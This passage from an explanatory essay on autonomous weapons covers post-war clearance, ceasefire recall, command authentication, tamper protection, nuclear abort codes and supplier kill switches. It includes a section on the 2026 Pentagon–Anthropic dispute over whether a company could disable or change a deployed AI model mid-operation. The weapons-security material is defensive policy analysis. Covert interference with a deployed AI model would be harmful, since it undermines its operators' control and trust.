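These duties could be easier to carry out for an autonomous munition than for a mine or a shell. The munition can record its position and send it to its owner until the link fails, and the owner knows which area it was searching. If A kept a log of every launch, with the last known position and whether the munition confirmed an explosion, it could give B a list of places to search. A would have to remove the target profiles first, but it has little military reason to withhold the locations once the fighting is over.

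Even with good records, much work would remain. Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026, while the country's new plan covers 132,000 km², or 13.2 million hectares (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September*). At that pace, clearing every hectare would take more than 800 years. The work should take much less time than that, because other organisations also clear land and surveys can release areas that turn out to be safe. Administrative rules also slow the work. Mine Action Review (2025) urged Ukraine to speed up permission for clearance organisations to use explosives, which they need to destroy duds on the spot.

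### Weapons still active when a ceasefire begins

Amended Protocol II has no separate rule for ceasefires. Its clearance duties begin when active hostilities cease, which probably covers a truce that holds for months but not one that lasts three days. Clearance during a ceasefire therefore depends largely on the terms the parties write into it.

Suppose A and B agree to stop fighting at noon, and at 11.40 A launches a munition that can search for targets for an hour. If A can still communicate with the munition, it should end the mission before noon, and a strike at 12.20 would breach any agreement that bans attacks after noon. If jamming has cut the link, A may be unable to stop it. A could have avoided the problem by launching nothing after 11.00, or by programming every munition to end its mission at noon. If it did neither, it should at least warn B, so that B can move its vehicles or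 shoot the munition down.

A weapon that stands guard for months needs a different solution, because an army can't wait for the battery to run out. If the weapon's permission to attack lapses every 24 hours unless a person renews it, A can stop renewing it the day before the ceasefire. Without such a time limit, soldiers may have to approach an armed weapon to switch it off, possibly in front of the enemy's lines.

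Scattered mines can't be recalled. If A dropped mines with a 15-day self-destruct setting on the eve of the ceasefire, they would start to explode on about the twelfth day of peace. B or an automatic system for returning fire might mistake the explosions for a new attack. A should therefore tell B where each minefield is and when the mines will destroy themselves, even if that reveals something about A's defences.

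The law does not always require A to hand over its minefield records immediately. While either side's forces are on the other's territory, Amended Protocol II allows both sides to withhold these records for security reasons, on a reciprocal basis. If a ceasefire leaves the front line inside one of the countries, the records could stay secret for years while civilians return to the fields. A ceasefire agreement can prevent this by requiring both sides to hand over the records at once, perhaps to a neutral organisation that marks the danger areas without revealing the rest.

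## How are weapons protected against capture and unauthorised commands?

An enemy who finds the invented munition in a field can study its target profile, copy its design or look for the secret keys that protect its radio link. An enemy can also try to send it orders while it is in the air. The Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed boat that intruders take over and steer into its host ship. A key from a captured weapon may also let an enemy send orders to others that are still flying.

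### Checking an order

The munition must first establish who sent a command. In the simplest arrangement, the operator's console and the munition share a secret key, a long random number. The console uses the key and the message to compute a short authentication code, which it sends with the message. The munition repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a 32-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. An enemy who made ten guesses a second throughout an hour-long flight would have about one chance in 120,000 of succeeding.

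A valid message can still be dangerous if an enemy records it and transmits it later. The console numbers its messages, and the munition ignores any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Suppose message 41 orders the munition to resume its search and message 42 orders it to abort. If an enemy replays message 41 after the munition has accepted message 42, the munition ignores it. Jamming destroys some messages, so the munition has to tolerate gaps in the numbering. An expiry time guards against an order that an enemy blocks and releases late.

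Dangerous actions should require more than one message. The Department of Defense recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving separate messages to arm and to fire, in that order, each triggered by a separate action of the controller. The two messages should not both originate inside the launching platform, so that one fault there cannot set off an attack. Each weapon should also have its own identifier and ignore arming and firing orders meant for another. The invented munition times its own dive, so it would have to receive both messages before then, one to arm it and one to permit it to attack.

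Limits on each person's powers reduce what a thief can do with a stolen console. The operator might be able to abort, divert or resume a search, but not enlarge the search area or change the target profile. A thief with the operator's console could then waste the munition but not send it to another town. The field engineer might be able to install software only when the weapon is on the ground and its warhead is disarmed. The department also wants a weapon to obey one authorised controller at a time, and a commander to be able to withdraw or transfer that controller's authority.

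### From start-up to capture

These checks give no protection if someone has replaced the software that performs them. A small program that nobody can alter should therefore run first, verify the army's digital signature on all the other software, and keep the warhead disarmed if the signature is wrong. The Department of Defense also wants a weapon system to start with its motor off and its weapons disabled, to confirm that its mission data are valid, and to compare copies of critical data held in different areas of memory. But a signature shows only that the army approved the software. If an intruder altered the software at the developer's office before the army signed it, the munition would start normally.

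Tamper detection covers physical interference with parts such as the engine, the battery housing and the warhead. It has to be turned off during maintenance, because otherwise an engineer who opens the casing might trigger the weapon's response. Access to the maintenance mode therefore needs as much protection as the weapon itself.

A munition that detects someone opening its casing should erase its keys and target profile and leave its warhead disarmed. Exploding would protect its secrets best, but could kill a civilian, such as a farmer who found it. Designers can keep the keys in memory that loses its contents without power, so that they disappear when the battery dies even if the tamper sensors fail. The record of what the munition attacked should survive, because investigators may need it. The munition could encrypt that record so that only its owner can read it, and a court might later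 order the owner to do so.

Designers can also limit what an enemy gains by capturing a munition. If 200 munitions share a key, the capture of one endangers the other 199, so each should have its own. Digital signatures give more protection, because the munition then holds only a public key, which can be used to check commands but not to create them. However, signatures can take too long to send over slow radio links. A common type has 512 bits, which most links can send easily, but the extremely low frequency radio used to reach submarines carries about one bit a minute after error correction, so a single signature would take more than eight hours.

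### The Predator video and the lost RQ-170

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones, using cheap software that anyone could buy. The video was unencrypted. American officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The intercepted video might have warned the militants that they were under surveillance. There is no public evidence that they controlled a drone or interfered with its flight.

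Two years later Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged the loss and asked for the drone back. Iran said its specialists had taken control of it and brought it down, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Iran later built drones of a similar shape, and Israel shot one down in 2018. Erasing the keys would not have stopped Iran from copying the shape, because anyone who has the aircraft can measure it.

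### What auditors found in 2018 and 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that the Predator was one of many vulnerable American weapons. In the tests it reviewed, conducted from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development, testers routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. The officials in charge still believed the weapons were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

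Those findings are now old, and the auditors did not identify the weapons. Developers may have corrected the faults before anyone used them. The Pentagon had also begun to change its policies by then, though in 2021 the same auditors found that some weapons contracts still left out cybersecurity requirements.

The latest audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the Pentagon made large staff cuts in 2025 at DOT&E, the independent office that oversees its weapons tests. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new weapons.

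This matters for autonomous weapons because the US Department of Defense relies on the same office to judge whether the ones it oversees have passed realistic tests, including tests against enemy action. A weapon that arrives by the fast route may never get that independent check, although the military services must still test it themselves. Outsiders may also find the results harder to follow. The watchdog group POGO reports that the Pentagon, citing operational security, removed the links to the office's public reports, though the files were still online on 17 August 2026.

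Attackers need less skill than they did in 2018. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an unskilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices that had weak passwords. The devices were not weapons, but the testers had found weak passwords in weapons too.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The longest-running example of keeping weapons from unauthorised users is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes PALs as a guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies.

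The United States first protected its nuclear weapons against unauthorised use because allies had access to them. In Germany, an American inspection team found a fully armed aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry, aged 18, on the tarmac. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, but Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

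The first locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half, and the most recent known type has twelve. Some locks also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, which can matter more than the code's length. Someone who could try one six-digit code a second, with no limit on attempts, would get through all one million in under 12 days. With five tries, the chance of success is one in 200,000.

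Designers soon realised that a thief was more likely to bypass the lock than to guess the code. They buried the lock deep inside the weapon and designed the weapon to become unusable after an attempted bypass until a factory rebuilt it. Erasing a munition's keys on capture follows the same principle. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the locks would resist an expert, because most of the design is secret.

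The American military resisted the locks for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. A well-known story holds that the secret code at American missile silos was 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses PALs with a different safeguard, called use control systems. If true, the story still shows how procedure can defeat a good lock.

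A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone without the code from starting an attack, but it cannot call off an attack that has begun. An enemy would gain by blocking the code, for instance by killing the people who hold it. War on the Rocks argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. A recall order can call off an attack, but an enemy would gain by sending a fake one.

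### General Power's objection to recall

No American nuclear missile can be recalled or disarmed in flight. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace this to an objection by General Thomas Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964. Power said that a recall or self-destruct device would create "a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the missile, meaning that people who knew its secrets could make it useless. His command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight.

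The mechanism was familiar, since missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that controllers could set off if a missile went off course. Controllers still end tests early. FlightGlobal reports that range safety staff terminated a new American anti-radar missile after its release in a fiscal year 2025 test. Power worried about who else might send the destruct command in a war.

Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, reply that engineers can now secure a radio link far better than in Power's day. They propose a one-way link through which the president could abort a mission, with codes set immediately before launch. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and it could receive signals except while hot gas surrounds the warhead during re-entry. They think an abort would work even in the few seconds left after that. This seems optimistic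 for the slowest signal they discuss, at 50 bits per second, because a 128-bit authentication code alone would take 2.6 seconds. The faster satellite links they also suggest would solve that problem, but there would still be little time for a second attempt.

They also cite Sherman Frankel, who pointed out in 1990 that a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already covered accidental launches. It requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident to immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Without a recall device, the United States could do little to keep that promise once a missile was in the air.

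Allen and Levin answer the fear of Soviet radio signals well, but they deal less convincingly with the "knowledge agents", who may be insiders. Encryption does not stop a person who legitimately holds the key, or someone who bribes that person. Splitting the code between several people would help. Recall could also make a launch more likely, because leaders who believed they could reverse it might act sooner on an uncertain warning. The other side would also see the missile coming and might retaliate before it learned, or believed, that the warhead had been disabled.

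These last two problems are much less serious for a single missile launched by accident. Nobody would have chosen to launch it, and it is better to tell the other side that the warhead is disarmed than that it will explode in 20 minutes.

### The cost of a false abort

Whether a weapon should have an abort command depends on what happens when an enemy sends it and what happens when nobody can.

| Weapon | Harm of a false abort | Harm of a missed abort | Chance to correct a flaw |
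|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap loitering munition | One munition wasted, and a radar survives | A busload of people may die | Good, because the army will launch more |
| One nuclear missile | One of about 400 American land-based missiles fails | A city may be destroyed, and nuclear war may follow | None after launch |
| All land-based nuclear missiles | A large part of the retaliation fails | Many cities may be destroyed | None after launch |

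Suppose an army launches 1,000 loitering munitions, costing $50,000 each, at enemy radars, and without an abort command two of them would each hit a bus carrying 20 people. If the operator can abort one of those two attacks, the command saves 20 lives. If the enemy manages to send a false abort to 5 per cent of the munitions, the army wastes $2.5 million, or $125,000 for each life saved. Some radars also survive and may help the enemy shoot down the army's pilots. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a cheap munition should usually have an abort command even if the enemy can sometimes misuse it. If false aborts became common, the army would notice and could change the keys before the next launch.

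An army would have no such opportunity with nuclear missiles, because it might discover the flaw only on the day it needed them. Suppose an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining any given abort code. If each of the 400 missiles has its own code and the thefts are independent, the enemy can stop four missiles on average and has practically no chance of stopping them all. If all 400 share a code, the average is still four, but the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of stopping every missile. Power's objection is therefore strongest against a shared code. Separate codes largely answer it, unless one insider has access to all of them or every receiver has the same fault. Even if the United States lost all 400 missiles, it would still have its submarines, which carry about half of its active arsenal.

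### Who should hold the switch?

Giving more people the power to abort raises the chance of preventing a mistake, but it also creates more keys to steal. Suppose each person watching the invented munition has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a bus in time. If the operator and a second observer can each abort alone, and they notice independently, the chance rises to 84 per cent. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft, the risk of a stolen key rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. For a munition, the better chance of preventing a mistake is worth the added risk of theft, so starting an attack should take two people but stopping it only one. Power feared that one person could disable a nuclear missile alone, so aborting one should take at least two.

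A manufacturer might also want a key, so that it could stop weapons obtained by thieves or a brutal customer. This has some merit. A manufacturer that knew about a strike on a hospital and could stop it would have a responsibility that an ordinary arms dealer does not have. But its key would give the enemy another point to attack. An employee who used the key to manage strikes during a war could also lose civilian protection, like the civilian operator at the console. And the customer would have to trust the manufacturer and its government even at the most dangerous point in a war.

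### Could Washington switch off exported F-35s?

That worry became public in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that "there is no kill switch", and the Belgian and Swiss authorities also rejected the idea that the United States could control the jets remotely. Nobody has produced public evidence of such a switch.

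A supplier can eventually ground an aircraft without sending it a remote command. Most F-35 customers depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats, though Israel has negotiated more independence than most. If Washington withdrew its support, the aircraft could still take off the next morning, but fewer could fly as parts ran out, and those that did would be less prepared for new threats. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, since the denials concerned an instant remote command and the more realistic danger was a slow loss of usefulness.

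An autonomous munition could depend on its supplier in much the same way as the piloted F-35 does. If B covers its radar vehicles with netting and the foreign developer refuses to update the recognition software, A's munitions may soon find nothing to attack. A buyer can protect itself by insisting on the right and the means to change the target profile and retrain the software. This makes the weapon more reliable for the buyer but gives the seller less say over its use.

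### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a similar argument broke out inside the United States over Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

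Government lawyers argued in the case that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the armed forces had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it could not do this to a model already running on the government's systems, and could not install an update there without approval.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, it answers the fear of sudden sabotage well. In the longer term, the Pentagon would still depend on the company, which could decline to supply the next version or renew a contract. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by keeping a tested copy of the model and a second supplier, without requiring the first to accept every use. The White House's later rule against unapproved interference by companies deals mainly with sudden sabotage. The Pentagon could at least see a refusal to sell in advance, which might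 not be true of a hidden change to a model in use.

### Cheap drones

Russia and Ukraine have produced millions of small attack drones, many from commercial parts. A lot of these drones sent unencrypted video that the other side could watch, much as the militants in Iraq had watched the Predators' video.

Authenticating a command costs very little, since even a cheap processor can do the calculation. Tamper sensors, secure chips and testing cost more. If a drone costs $500 and full protection adds $100, an army with $5 million can buy 10,000 unprotected drones or about 8,300 protected ones. In purely military terms, the protected drones are the better purchase only if each is at least 20 per cent more likely to succeed. A commander short of drones may well doubt that, especially if jamming stops far more drones than forged commands do.

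Managing the keys may be the bigger obstacle. A unit that receives 1,000 drones a week from a dozen workshops has to match each one to a console and replace the keys whenever it loses a console. Crews under fire want to fly any drone with any console. Sharing one key across all the drones makes that easy, but then a single captured drone can expose the key to all of them.

Under Directive 3000.09, protection should suit the harm that interference could cause. An army should judge that harm by how many drones share a weakness, because an intruder who could command every drone of one type could do a great deal of damage, even if each carried only a 2 kg charge. A sensible minimum is to authenticate every command and have the console load a fresh key into the drone just before launch. Drones in storage would then contain no keys to steal, and a captured drone would reveal only the key for a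 flight that was already over. An expensive tamper-proof casing would add little protection unless the drone also carried a target profile or recognition software worth hiding.
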